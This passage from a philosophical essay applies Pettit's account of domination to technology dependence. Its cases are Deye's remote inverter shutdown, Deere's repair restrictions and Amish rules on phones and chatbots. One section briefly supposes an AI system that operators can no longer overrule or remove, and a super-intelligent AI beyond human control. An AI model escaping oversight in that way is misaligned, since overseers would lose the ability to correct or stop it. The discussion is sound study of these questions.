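By this standard, the village that replaced its diesel generator with solar panels and three inverters seems to have done well. An inverter that wears out is a thing in Rousseau's sense. But if an inverter runs only while its maker authorises it, the village also depends on the maker's decisions, and when the inverter stops, its owner may not be able to tell whether the maker withdrew authorisation or the machine broke. The same difficulty arises in *Emile*, where the tutor secretly arranges many of the obstacles the child meets, and the child mistakes the tutor's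 plans for facts of nature.

### Pettit on unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the most influential modern account of what is wrong with depending on people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains it, one agent dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices at its own discretion, even if it never does. The standard example is a slaveholder who is kind. The people he enslaves may go years without being beaten or given orders, but only because he prefers it, and he could change his mind at any time.

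For the same reason, Pettit does not count good character as protection. He asks for external checks that remove the powerful party's option of interfering or keep anyone from seriously considering it. A software company's promise never to switch off a customer's pumps therefore gives little protection unless somebody else can enforce it. Pettit also offers an informal test: whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A town engineer who avoids criticising a supplier in public for fear of a slower repair fails this test, even if the supplier has always been prompt.

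Pettit distinguishes three forms of interference: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, and misrepresenting it. Someone who wants to stop a neighbour cycling could crush the bicycle, puncture its tyre, or persuade the neighbour that only idiots ride bikes. A company that controls a machine's software can interfere in the same three ways, for example by shutting a pump down, running it at half speed until the customer pays, or making it display a fault that does not exist.

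To apply the account to a machine, we can ask who could cut off the supply, on what grounds, and what would stop them. In Birch, the invented town that scrapped its hand-operated valves, the firm that maintains the control system could cut off the water if it can log in remotely or withhold a licence key. Anyone who buys the firm could do the same, as could a government that can give it orders.

The firm's grounds for suspending service depend mostly on the contract, which might require 90 days without payment or leave the decision to the firm's discretion. Separate checks could stop the firm from going beyond the contract, such as a court, a regulator, a rival supplier who could take over within a day, or a switch in the plant that disconnects the firm altogether.

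The more a town depends on the firm, in Emerson's sense, the stronger the check has to be. A firm that withheld Birch's controls for a month could demand nearly €1,272,000. If Birch had an even chance of winning in court, the penalty, including repayment of the fee, would have to exceed €2,544,000 to make the threat unprofitable. Alder, which kept its valves and would lose only €398,000, would need a penalty of just over €796,000. This assumes that the firm cares only about money and not about its other customers' opinion. Under that assumption, fallback capacity is not only a precaution against breakdowns but also reduces the legal protection a town needs against its supplier.

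Critics object that Pettit's definition covers too much. Almost anyone could cut a neighbour's power cable, but it would be absurd to conclude that all neighbours dominate one another. Defenders usually reply that the power to interfere counts as domination only if someone could use it without serious risk of punishment. A neighbour who cut the cable would risk arrest, but a supplier whose contract lets it suspend service at its discretion may face no penalty, which makes its power over the town much more troubling.

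### Could an AI system dominate, or only its owner?

Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett hold that only agents, meaning things that can act intentionally on their beliefs and desires, can dominate. A company can qualify because its members have organised themselves to act together, but a relay cannot. If a learned model sets the chlorine dose in a water plant and residents cannot challenge it, then on this view the party dominating them is the utility or supplier that installed the model and could replace it. The model is a means of domination, as a law or a locked gate might be.

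This answer has the practical advantage of giving people somebody to complain to. A court can fine a company or order it to change its software. Owners who blame an algorithm for a harmful decision have usually chosen that algorithm, and it would be odd if that choice reduced their responsibility.

The opposing answer starts from cases in which no person seems to make the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses what the economist Yanis Varoufakis calls "algo-bosses", programs that assign work in some warehouses and respond to missed targets by cutting workers' hours or dismissing them. Workers typically cannot contest these decisions. Some philosophers conclude that a system of rules and institutions can dominate people even when no particular person does. Republicans reply that someone still owns the warehouse and approved the program. That seems right about most warehouses,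 but it is less convincing if treating workers more gently than competitors do would bankrupt the owner.

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas starts from Pettit's definition and argues that even seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens, because the liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on such systems. Her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies the idea to sectors such as healthcare and includes indirect users. A patient could be subject to a hospital's model, and to whoever controls it, without knowing the model exists. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a related argument about social media and advertising, where algorithms can influence people without their noticing and people have little power over the algorithms.

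Another argument for the second answer is that an AI system might itself become an agent. Companies already count as agents without having a single mind, so an AI system that pursued goals over months could plausibly count as one too. Some philosophers have argued from Pettit's premises that a super-intelligent AI would dominate humanity even if it were kind, because only its kindness would protect people. The philosopher Morgan Luck tests this argument by applying it to God, who is also usually described as far more powerful than people and beyond their control. If the argument implies that a perfectly good God is a tyrant, it may be flawed. A defender could accept the conclusion about God, or point out that people can still decide whether to build a super-intelligent AI.

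Philosophers also disagree about what makes domination bad. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares his theory with that of Niko Kolodny, who thinks people should have "no other individual as master" but does not tie this ideal closely to freedom. If domination is bad because it ranks someone below another individual, the objection applies to a machine only if the machine is an individual. An objection to being exposed to an uncontrolled will would apply to any machine that has a will and that nobody can overrule.

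Depending on the equipment that now runs essential services is better described as depending on whoever controls it. An engineer can replace the model that forecasts demand or adjusts a dose, and a person or firm decides whether to do so. That would change if a plant's operators could no longer reliably overrule or remove an AI system that was pursuing aims of its own. The system itself could then cut off the supply, so people would depend on it too.

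Automation can also reduce domination. Suppose a clerk in a town short of water decides each morning who may water their garden. Residents have to please the clerk. If the council installs a controller that applies one published limit to every house, they no longer have to, which is close to what Rousseau hoped for from law. But somebody can edit the limit, so the residents have gained only if that person answers to them.

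### The Deye inverters

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, dates the shutdown to 15 November and includes a photograph of one inverter's screen. The message on the screen said that owners were not allowed to use the unit in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, and gave a contact for each country. The American contact was Sol-Ark, a US company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own brand.

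Both companies gave statements to the German news site heise online, which published them in *Photovoltaics*. Deye said its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States that are not certified to the American UL safety standards or not listed by local utilities. To prevent unsafe use, Deye said, it had built in a mechanism that regularly checks whether each unit is authorised and displays a warning if the check fails. It also said it could not provide support in the United States because it does not sell inverters there, but it advised owners to contact their vendor or Deye. Sol-Ark denied responsibility and objected that the message wrongly suggested Sol-Ark could service the units.

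The accounts differ on most of the points that an owner would want to know.

| | Deye | Sol-Ark | Owners and bloggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many units | "A few" | No figure | No reliable count |
| Where | United States only | United States, including Puerto Rico | Also Canada, Panama and Costa Rica |
| What stopped them | An automatic check, with no human action | Deye's actions, which Sol-Ark does not control | A command sent over the internet |
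| Which units | Units without US approval | Deye-branded units that sellers had no authority to sell | At least one European model, according to its owner |

The reports from outside the United States contradict Deye, but they come from forum posts, phone calls and blog comments. Reports that Sol-Ark's own inverters had also stopped were probably wrong, since BornCity published a correction from its original source and Sol-Ark gave the same account. The photograph does not prove that any unit stopped in Britain or Pakistan, because a screen in Ohio could have shown the same message listing those countries.

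Many of the affected units appear to have been grey-market imports, which are genuine products sold outside the maker's authorised channels. Sol-Ark had reportedly held the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States since 2018 and had gone to court over other companies' sales. The shutdown may therefore have been based on a safety rule, the sales contract, or both. The buyers were not parties to that contract, and those who bought second-hand might not have known about it.

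BornCity infers that Deye sent a shutdown command, while Deye describes a check that ran by itself. The difference matters little to an owner's dependence on Deye, because Deye designed the check and decided which units would pass. Similarly, if a landlord fits a lock that closes on a set date, it makes little difference to the tenant that the landlord did nothing that day. The distinction would matter for judging intent, and for whether owners could have avoided the shutdown by keeping their inverters offline, as BornCity believes they could.

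So Deye could cut the supply on grounds it defined itself, and an owner in the United States had little means of stopping it. Neither company's published statement mentions an order from a court or a regulator. Sol-Ark offered owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of December, which helped those who could afford one but did not restore the use of the units they had already bought.

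How much the shutdown hurt depended on whether the owner had another source of power. A household on the public grid would mainly have lost savings on its bill. A commenter on BornCity's post claimed to have spent 16 days at a property in Costa Rica without electricity, running water, a working toilet or hot meals before Deye supplied an unlocking code. Nobody has verified this. If it is true, Deye could also undo the shutdown, even in a country that by the company's account was never affected.

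An authorisation check could also stop the two spare inverters the village plans to keep, along with the units in use. Spares of another make, or ones that work without authorisation, would protect the village better. Neither company's account involves a learned model, so the owners depended on ordinary software and the company behind it.

### When strangers could shut them down

A maker's remote access can also let intruders control a machine. In April 2026, pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* reported that the security firm Jakkaru had found a serious flaw in small inverters from another Chinese manufacturer, AP Systems. An attacker could have taken complete control of the devices over the internet and shut down many at once. Jakkaru found about 100,000 vulnerable devices online. It told AP Systems in November 2025, the company patched the flaw,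 and Jakkaru published its findings on 4 March 2026.

An attack on these devices alone would probably not have caused a blackout, though reports of this kind often suggest that an attacker could black out a country. Each device delivers at most about 800 watts, so 100,000 of them in full sun would produce 80 megawatts, and the continental European grid holds reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. However, Jakkaru suspected that the flaw affected more products, and AP Systems has around 600,000 installations worldwide.

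The flaw meant that nobody could tell owners who might cut the supply. Unlike an unknown intruder, a manufacturer can be identified and has a reputation to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether such an intruder dominates anyone. Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mugger has only opportunistic power, which differs from power that a society's laws and customs support. On her view, if the law accepts a manufacturer's right to lock its products, the manufacturer could dominate owners in a way that a hacker could not. In practice the two need different remedies, because a patch that keeps strangers out usually leaves the manufacturer's access unchanged.

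Fears about inverters also go beyond the evidence. Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries, but SolarQuotes' *Solar Inverter Security Scare* pointed out that the report relied on anonymous sources and did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The claim may be true, but a feature that Deye openly acknowledged is enough to explain what happened to its customers, without any secret hardware.

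In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law to block remote Chinese access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. For these sites, the law removes the option of using that access to interfere, as Pettit recommends, so no one has to guess a manufacturer's intentions. It doesn't cover households with a few kilowatts of rooftop solar, or access by manufacturers from other countries.

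### Software locks on farm machinery

A farmer can own a tractor outright and still be unable to make it run. If a sensor fails in harvest week, the farmer can buy and install a new one, but the new part may not work until someone uses special software to pair it with the tractor. Certain emissions faults also put the engine into "limp mode", and someone needs software to restore it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Deere & Company in January 2025, and five states are now parties to the case. They alleged that Deere had illegally monopolised repairs of John Deere equipment, causing delays and higher prices. The FTC maintains that Deere makes the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on this equipment, and that it gave them only to its authorised dealers. According to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, Deere called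 the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not directly provide them.

Unlike Deye's check, which stopped inverters that worked, Deere's restrictions kept broken tractors from working again, so a farmer could go years without noticing Deere's power. A three-day wait for a dealer does little harm in January but may ruin part of the crop in a wet September. Some farmers hacked the software on their own machines to get them running, according to a news report quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

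Deere has now agreed to two settlements. The first resolves lawsuits that farmers brought in 2022. Deere (2026) announced it on 6 April and stressed that it involved no finding of wrongdoing. The company will pay $99 million and provide digital repair tools for ten years. DTN's *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026) reported the court's preliminary approval on 18 May. The class has more than 200,000 members, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026), so if all of them claimed, the average payment would be under $495 before legal costs. Members can object until 4 December 2026, and the judge will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027.

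The tools are probably worth more to farmers than the cash. News From The States reports that the changes to Deere's practices, which farmers receive without filing a claim, are worth an estimated $293.9 million to $648 million.

The second settlement, with the FTC and the states, came on 8 July 2026. *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Deere neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, including the software for pairing parts and ending limp mode, and instruct dealers not to retaliate against anyone who uses these resources. The order will have the force of law once Judge Iain Johnston signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

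This is an external check of the kind Pettit has in mind, because Deere will no longer be the only judge of who may repair a tractor. It has several limits. The parties' proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) requires "fair and reasonable terms" but lets Deere charge for access by subscription. Deere has to share a new tool only once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. For a few models, some functions also depend on the approval of an engine supplier that the public text calls only "Company A". Deere must try to obtain that approval, but farmers with those engines still depend on the supplier's decision.

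The order lasts ten years, unless Deere breaks its terms and the court extends it, but a tractor can last much longer. The check also depended on political decisions that could have gone the other way. Mondaq's *Right To Repair* (2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented when the agency filed the suit in the last days of the Biden administration, partly because he thought negotiations might settle the matter. The agency later reached the settlement under his leadership.

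Few farmers seem to use the tools so far. In September 2026, *Wired*, as quoted by Tsai, put the number of daily users of Deere's self-repair service at about a thousand and suggested that many customers did not know about it. But people need a repair tool only when something breaks, so daily use is a poor measure of the service's value. A farmer who never opens the software may still get a faster and cheaper repair, because the dealer knows the farmer could do the job without them. An alternative can therefore protect someone who never uses it, much as Pettit argues that power can do harm even when it is not used.

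A right to repair also leaves in place other powers, such as the ability to lock a machine remotely. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian soldiers had taken John Deere machines from a dealership in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved them to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. The same capability could disable a machine whose owner was in a dispute with the manufacturer, and that owner would need protection beyond a repair manual.

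### Is independence the wrong ideal?

In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe disabilities, questions why anyone should want to be independent at all. She starts from the fact that everyone begins life completely in someone else's care. Many people return to that condition in illness or old age, and some never leave it. The people who look after them often cannot earn a living at the same time, so they come to depend on others too. Kittay argues that theories about free and equal adults ignore both groups, and that some adults can seem independent only because somebody else is doing the caring.

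Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He criticised Aristotle's admiration for the "great-souled" man, who likes to give help but is ashamed to receive it. MacIntyre thought this man was deceiving himself. People learn to reason for themselves only because parents and teachers spend years helping them, and they go on needing others to correct their mistakes. A good community therefore needs what he called virtues of acknowledged dependence, such as gratitude and a willingness to help people who can never help in return.

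If they are right, ranking people or communities by how little they need is badly mistaken. A household in which someone uses a ventilator would rank near the bottom, although nobody there has done anything wrong and trying harder would not improve its position. The objection also applies to communities that pride themselves on managing alone while neighbours, customers or unpaid relatives do much of the work.

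Kittay's objection also raises a problem for Pettit's definition. A nurse who cleans a wound could infect it instead, and a parent could harm a child. If unchecked power is domination even when nobody abuses it, loving care seems to count as domination too. Pettit accepts this in part, conceding that without law, caring parents would dominate their children just as uncaring ones would. Kittay proposes instead that unequal power becomes domination only when the stronger person abuses it. Several feminist philosophers have rejected her definition because it implies that a wife who avoids her husband's violence by constantly flattering him is not dominated as long as the flattery works.

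The better reply is that Pettit objects to unchecked power, not to need. Many American states restrict when a utility may cut off a home where someone relies on medical equipment. Under such a law, a household with a ventilator needs as much electricity as before, but it no longer has to rely on the sympathy of the billing staff, because the utility has largely lost the option of disconnecting it. Similarly, laws against child abuse leave children as dependent on their parents as ever but make the parents' power much less arbitrary.

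This reply only partly answers the objection. Fear of punishment may stop a carer from hitting someone, but it will not make the carer patient or attentive, and people who need care need those qualities too. MacIntyre's virtues seem indispensable between people who know one another, but they offer much less protection against an inverter manufacturer on another continent that has never met its customers. The case for external checks is stronger with such a company than in a family.

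Checks on power also create their own dependence. Someone who relies on a court order needs judges to enforce it, and communities that live by a legal exemption need lawmakers to keep granting it. These checks don't help when a storm or a worn-out part causes the failure, so the household with the ventilator needs a charged battery as well as the law against disconnection.

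## What do the Amish still rely on?

The Amish are a Christian group of about 400,000 people of Swiss and German origin, who live mainly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana and are known for travelling by horse and buggy. An Amish church tries to judge a machine before its members own one, whereas the owners of Deye inverters and John Deere tractors learned how much control the manufacturer had kept only after buying the machines. The church worries more about a machine's effect on the community than about its manufacturer. The Amish are a good test of whether people become independent of machines by refusing them.

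### How a church decides

Each Amish congregation has its own rules, called the Ordnung, from the German word for order. The rules are usually unwritten, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. Old Order churches forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to take electricity from public lines. Members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and the church may excommunicate those who break that promise.

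A 2015 essay on mobile phones by the historian Steven Nolt, *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes how Amish rules change. A congregation has roughly 16 to 20 households, led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Members review the rules, called the Ordnung, twice a year before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide alone, but he can delay a vote or ignore something new as it spreads. Because the meetings mostly reaffirm old customs, much of the change happens between them. A church may renew its ban on telephones in the home without settling how far from the house a shared phone must be. Somebody then puts one in his workshop, and over the next months or years his neighbours either get used to it or ask him to take it out.

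According to Nolt, the main danger these churches see in technology is that it makes individuals "self-reliant and independent". A man who owns a car can go where he likes without asking anyone. The churches therefore distinguish owning from using. An Amish man may hire a non-Amish driver, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights that she would not install at home. Because they don't own the car or the building, they give up control and stay indebted to somebody else. A firm with an Amish partner may even operate well outside the Ordnung if outsiders control 51 per cent of the shares.

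The Amish object to mains electricity for similar reasons, though they do not consider electricity itself wrong. A family with a socket in every room would in effect have decided in advance whether to buy the next appliance. A family that uses batteries for the clock, naphtha gas for the lamps and propane for the refrigerator has to decide on each one separately. The rules are strictest in schools, most of which have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump, and loosest on distant building sites.

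Churches also differ a great deal. *Lessons of Amish Hackers* (Kelly, 2010) describes groups that allow tractors only with steel wheels, so that nobody can use them as cars, and others that let a diesel engine run the threshing machine as long as horses pull it. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask neighbours to make calls for them. Mobile phones, however, had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least ten years by 2015. Haredi Jews in Israel, who also limit technology for religious reasons, drive cars and increasingly use filtered smartphones (The Times of Israel, *After years studying Haredi Jews, Israeli researcher feels at home*).

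### Three workarounds and the networks behind them

Lindsay Ems, who now teaches media studies at Butler University, spent three years studying the Amish in Indiana, starting in 2012. She interviewed about 30 people according to her own account in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, or 35 according to Nolt's (2023) review of her book *Virtually Amish*. The interviewees were businesspeople, and many were also church leaders. For *Critical Making*, she also examined devices advertised in an Amish trade journal.

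The people Ems met cared little about how a device worked and a great deal about how adopting it would affect the community. She found that conversation shaped much of the behavior usually credited to rules. Ministers taught the "proper use" of a device, members adapted older arrangements to newer ones, and using a device properly became a sign of belonging. Her sample suits a study of business technology but is less informative about factory workers or the strictest churches.

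The black-box phone is an ordinary desk telephone wired to a box that connects it to the local mobile network. It takes its power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Joe, a business owner, had a prototype in a plywood case. About 100 building crews left his settlement every day and needed to make calls. Members had bought mobile phones for this, but several ministers wanted them to give the phones up, because they feared that private texts would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would lead them to pornography. The black-box phone cannot send texts or open web pages, and it does not fit in a pocket. A whole crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the calls.

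The black box phone works only as long as a mobile carrier keeps its network running. In Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, Nolt came across churches whose members had replaced their mobile phones with similar boxes from companies such as Verizon and AT&T. The box limits how a phone can affect its users, but they depend on the carrier as much as before. The crew also needs a vehicle, which an Old Order member may not own.

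The offline word processor comes closer to independence. Allen Hoover, who belongs to a related horse-and-buggy Mennonite church, designed it to handle only business paperwork. It has programs for text, spreadsheets, drawing and accounts, but no modem, sound, photographs or games. Hoover says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* that he wanted every unit to be identical because he had noticed that 50 home computers will be set up in 50 different ways. He guesses he sells about 400 a year. The machines originally cost $800 and have been on sale since 2004, or since 2005 according to Ems.

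Once someone has the machine, no distant company has to keep it running, so its owner is in much the same position as the village with a local computer and a spare. The owner still depends on outsiders when the machine is made, upgraded or replaced. Programmers around the world maintain the free software Hoover uses, including the Linux operating system, LibreOffice and FreeCAD, and the chips come from the same few factories as everyone else's. Some communities banned the machine for being too close to a computer. More often, Hoover says, communities started with it, grew impatient because he would not add programs, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world".

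PcFreeMail, the third arrangement, turns email into faxes. Daniel, a furniture maker whom Ems interviewed, used neither email nor the internet, and his mostly non-Amish business contacts had gradually moved their ordering online. He found the service in a monthly Amish business paper. Customers' emails now come out of the fax machine in his office, and he can answer them. The service is much slower than an ordinary ordering system, and Ems regards the slowness as part of its purpose.

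Daniel needs a telephone company to carry the fax, the internet to carry the customer's message, and PcFreeMail to connect the two. Someone with ordinary email needs only an internet connection and a mail provider. By keeping the internet out of his workshop, Daniel has taken on an extra supplier, probably one with few competitors. If PcFreeMail closed, he would have to persuade his customers to telephone him.

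None of the three needs a machine-learning model. They are telephones and ordinary software, and the Amish would depend on them in the same way if AI did not exist.

### Milk, drivers, hospitals and parts

Few Amish families now live mainly off the land. Until the 1960s most had small mixed farms, according to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*, which calls the move to other work the biggest change in Amish society in a century. *Performing Amish Agrarianism* (Welk-Joerger, 2021) collects several estimates from other researchers.

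| Where | Published | Share who farm for a living |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes County, Ohio | 2010 | 8% of households |
| Lancaster County, Pennsylvania | 2010 | About 40% of households |
| United States as a whole | 2013 | One-third to half |
| All the large settlements | 2018 | Under 20% |

Either farming in Lancaster County fell by half in eight years or the researchers counted differently. A steep fall is plausible because land there is scarce and expensive and Amish families are large. Because Lancaster and Holmes differ, "the Amish" is also too broad a category for judging who could feed themselves.

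The families who still farm depend on buyers. Many in Lancaster County sell Grade A milk, the kind people drink, which American standards require farms to cool to 7°C within two hours of milking. In the late 1960s milk companies pressed these farmers to install refrigerated tanks, which conflicted with the ban on mains power. The bishops negotiated for all the farmers, and the two sides agreed on tanks cooled by diesel power and stirred by battery power, with no collection on Sundays. This was Emerson's remedy of bargaining as a group. A single farmer who refused to sell milk on Sundays would probably have lost his buyer.

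More traditional farmers milk by hand and sell the milk in cans to cheese plants, usually for less money. They avoid the tank but still need a plant that will take cans.

Suppose a farm has 45 cows that each give 25 litres a day, and a tank that holds 2,500 litres. If the milk lorry stops coming, the tank fills in a little over two days. Then the family must make cheese, feed the milk to animals or pour it away. They will not go hungry, but they will have no income to pay for fuel and feed.

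In the summer of 2013, Welk-Joerger visited 84 Amish dairy farms and 12 others with salesmen from a feed company in central Pennsylvania, and saw how close the ties with suppliers could be. The salesmen called every week to take orders, check the herd and advise on what the cows should eat. Most of the company's dairy customers were Amish, so it had to respect their rules to stay in business. But the company could replace any one farm, typically with 40 or 50 cows, more easily than the farm could replace the company.

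Amish families who have left farming depend on the wider economy in other ways. In northern Indiana, many Amish men work in factories that assemble recreational vehicles. When sales collapsed in the recession of 2008 and 2009, unemployment around Elkhart reached nearly one in five, and Amish workers were among those who lost their jobs. Limiting technology at home did not protect their wages, which depended on customers who could no longer get credit.

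The Amish need hired drivers to travel beyond buggy range, even for mutual aid, which they take very seriously. Amish America, the website about Amish life that published *The Amish "Black Box" Phone*, has also reported on crews heading south for five months to rebuild homes damaged by Hurricane Helene. The crews had the skills and were willing to go, but the website reported that they needed drivers.

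Most Amish people will also go to an ordinary hospital for surgery or a dangerous birth. Their churches pool money for the bills but cannot provide an operating theatre. The hospital runs on public electricity, and if it uses a machine-learning model to read scans, it uses the model for Amish patients too. Some Amish men also help their non-Amish neighbours by serving in volunteer fire companies and emergency medical units.

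The Amish also buy many of their tools and some farm equipment, as Elizabethtown College notes, and Amish mechanics build or adapt machines to fit their community's rules. A good mechanic can keep an old diesel engine running for decades, which increases endurance much as repair did in Turyshev's settlement, but he still needs fuel, bearings and batteries from outside.

If the public grid failed for a week, an Old Order household with gas lamps, a horse and a hand pump would lose far less than its neighbours. Its sensitivity is low for light, local travel and perhaps water, and it uses its fallbacks every day. Its income is much more exposed, and it needs that income to buy gas for its lamps.

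### ChatGPT in Holmes County

Erik German, reporting from Holmes County, wrote that about 2,600 Amish churches each make their own decisions about technology (*Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, New York Magazine, May 2026; carried in part by the aggregator QOSHE, 2026). He visited Daniel Wengerd, a minister in an Old Order church that bans smartphones and social media but allows electric bicycles, flip phones, solar electricity and a filtered internet connection.

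The men German met used chatbots mainly for business. Futurism, a technology news site that summarised the article, lists emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Daniel's cousin Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, tested ChatGPT soon after it came out and decided that it "could actually be a good thing". Another relative, 19-year-old John, sells chickens and manages property. He leaves the chatbot at work, so he can't lie in bed asking it questions, and at home he rides a horse or feeds the chickens.

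John's brother Lewis works for a concrete contractor who asked him to research an excavating machine. He had no computer to hand, so he used his flip phone to dial 1-800-CHATGPT, which let him speak to the chatbot. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* remarks on the mix of a 1960s telephone service, a 2000s phone and the latest software. The call also shows a weakness in rules about devices. Lewis's church had banned smartphones but permitted flip phones, presumably because a flip phone could do so little. The same phone, unchanged, can now reach an AI system through an ordinary call.

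Few Amish people seem to have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that under 10 per cent of those have tried it. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5 per cent. Yoder's estimate is an impression rather than a survey result, and Amish America questions whether he allowed for young people, who often have easier access to smartphones. The users named in the summaries all belong to the Wengerd family, which German calls a clan of early adopters. Their experience shows what an Old Order business may do with a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what the Amish in general are doing.

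### Radical monopoly

Ian Wengerd told German that if he had to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." The people he deals with now use other ways to communicate, though his fax machine presumably works as well as it did in 1995 and no supplier has threatened to cut him off.

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and critic of industrial society, called this kind of pressure "radical monopoly" in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). In a radical monopoly, one type of product takes over how a need is met, whichever company makes it, and people lose the ability to meet the need in their own way. By contrast, if one company had an ordinary monopoly on cola, thirsty people could still drink water. Illich's best-known example of a radical monopoly is the car. Once most people drive, shops and jobs move to places that only drivers can easily reach, and fast roads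 cut across the footpaths, so even people who can walk well need a car.

In Emerson's terms, dependence has risen because alternatives have disappeared, even though the person wants no more than before. Switching car makers does not reduce this dependence. Neither does refusing to drive, since that does not bring the shops any closer.

Amish business owners describe something similar. The furniture maker Daniel kept the same habits when his customers started ordering online. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was getting harder to stay in business without some connection. According to Peaceful Societies (2017), an Amish man who owned a meat counter in a Philadelphia market used a basic website and told a reporter, "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business."

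The monopoly is stronger in some trades than in others. Around 2015, some Amish shops still advertised a half-hour before breakfast as the best time to telephone, and customers evidently accepted this. The Lancaster deli owner in a Michigan Public (2013) report kept his accounts with pencil and paper, although he would have loved accounting software. A deli can probably operate this way for years, but Ian's company takes on state and federal work, where a firm that cannot exchange documents online may be unable to even quote a price.

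Government offices can remove an alternative more completely than customers can, since a builder cannot take his permit application to a rival county. According to CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit*, lawyers for two Amish congregations in Minnesota say that Mille Lacs County replaced its paper building-permit form with an electronic one during the Covid pandemic, offered nothing else for a long time, and later restored the paper form for an extra $50. The county would not comment on ongoing cases. If the lawyers' account is accurate, the alternative exists again, but almost everyone who pays the extra charge is someone who cannot use the website.

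Ian's remark was about having only fax and voicemail, a problem that email alone would solve. It is often read as a statement about AI, and Futurism presents it that way, writing that he would be out of business without technology, "chatbots included". If ChatGPT disappeared tomorrow, he could write his own letters, as he did a few years ago. More than 95 per cent of the settlement has apparently never tried a chatbot and still makes a living. Illich's account fits the internet in Holmes County fairly well but does not yet fit AI, though it could if buyers came to expect a detailed quotation within minutes.

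### Are the rules inconsistent?

*Amish Integrity?* (2026), a post on the American blog Ethics Alarms, responds to German's article by arguing that a church cannot coherently accept artificial intelligence while rejecting televisions, cars and mains electricity. The blogger had admired the Amish for the courage of their convictions but now thought they made up the rules as they went along. Scholars know this old complaint well. An article from the *Mennonite Quarterly Review*, hosted by Goshen College (2016), says that to most Americans it "seems blatantly hypocritical" to allow a phone booth at the end of the lane but no telephone in the house.

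The Amish do not claim to be avoiding advanced technology or making everything they need, so the complaint is unfair. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of Amish life, told Michigan Public that they see themselves as pilgrims on the way to heaven, who should not become too embedded in this world. They also want to keep each person answerable to the others. For those purposes, a telephone's location matters more than how advanced it is. Amish households in Lancaster County had telephones at home in the early 1900s. They disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines had caused a series of quarrels, and later put up shared booths outdoors. With a booth, a family can call the vet without having a telephone in the house to interrupt its evenings.

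The same aims explain why the Amish can hire drivers without breaking their principles. A family that has to arrange and pay for every trip will make fewer trips and spend more time near its neighbours. Hiring a driver makes the family more dependent on an outsider, but the goal is to slow life down rather than to be self-sufficient.

A better version of the charge is that the Amish fall short of their own aims. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. One was a minister, a 57-year-old entrepreneur with a smartphone and a Facebook account, who told her that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. She concludes that members have some freedom to adapt, and that keeping such use discreet shows respect for shared values. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of religion who reviewed her book in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*,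 was not persuaded. He compared her argument to being told that his son respects his values because the son breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the internet but rarely stop business owners from using it, and the owners keep their use out of sight.

Weaver-Zercher seems right on this point. The old rules worked partly because neighbours could see a car or a television aerial. In 2014 an Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster County that a phone with internet access makes each person's choices private, so nobody can help them choose well. People who hide their phones lose the correction that the rules exist to provide.

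A chatbot raises the same difficulty even when the church permits it. The black-box phone was acceptable because the whole crew could hear the conversation. A man typing to ChatGPT in his office is alone, and the limit on home use depends on his own restraint. Daniel Wengerd used the chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine's note. She found it funny and was touched, but she could tell it was "so not my husband". The note did no great harm, but it brought a tool permitted for business into the marriage, and a church that wants to keep the two apart would have reason to discuss it at its next review.

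So the rules themselves aren't hypocritical, although the charge is partly true of some people who live under them. It is also unclear whether the churches control the pace of change. They have delayed and reshaped many devices, but Hoover expects the argument over smartphones to end in "a big split" among the Lancaster Amish, and an owner who must choose between the rules and his business may feel he has little choice left.

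### What others could learn

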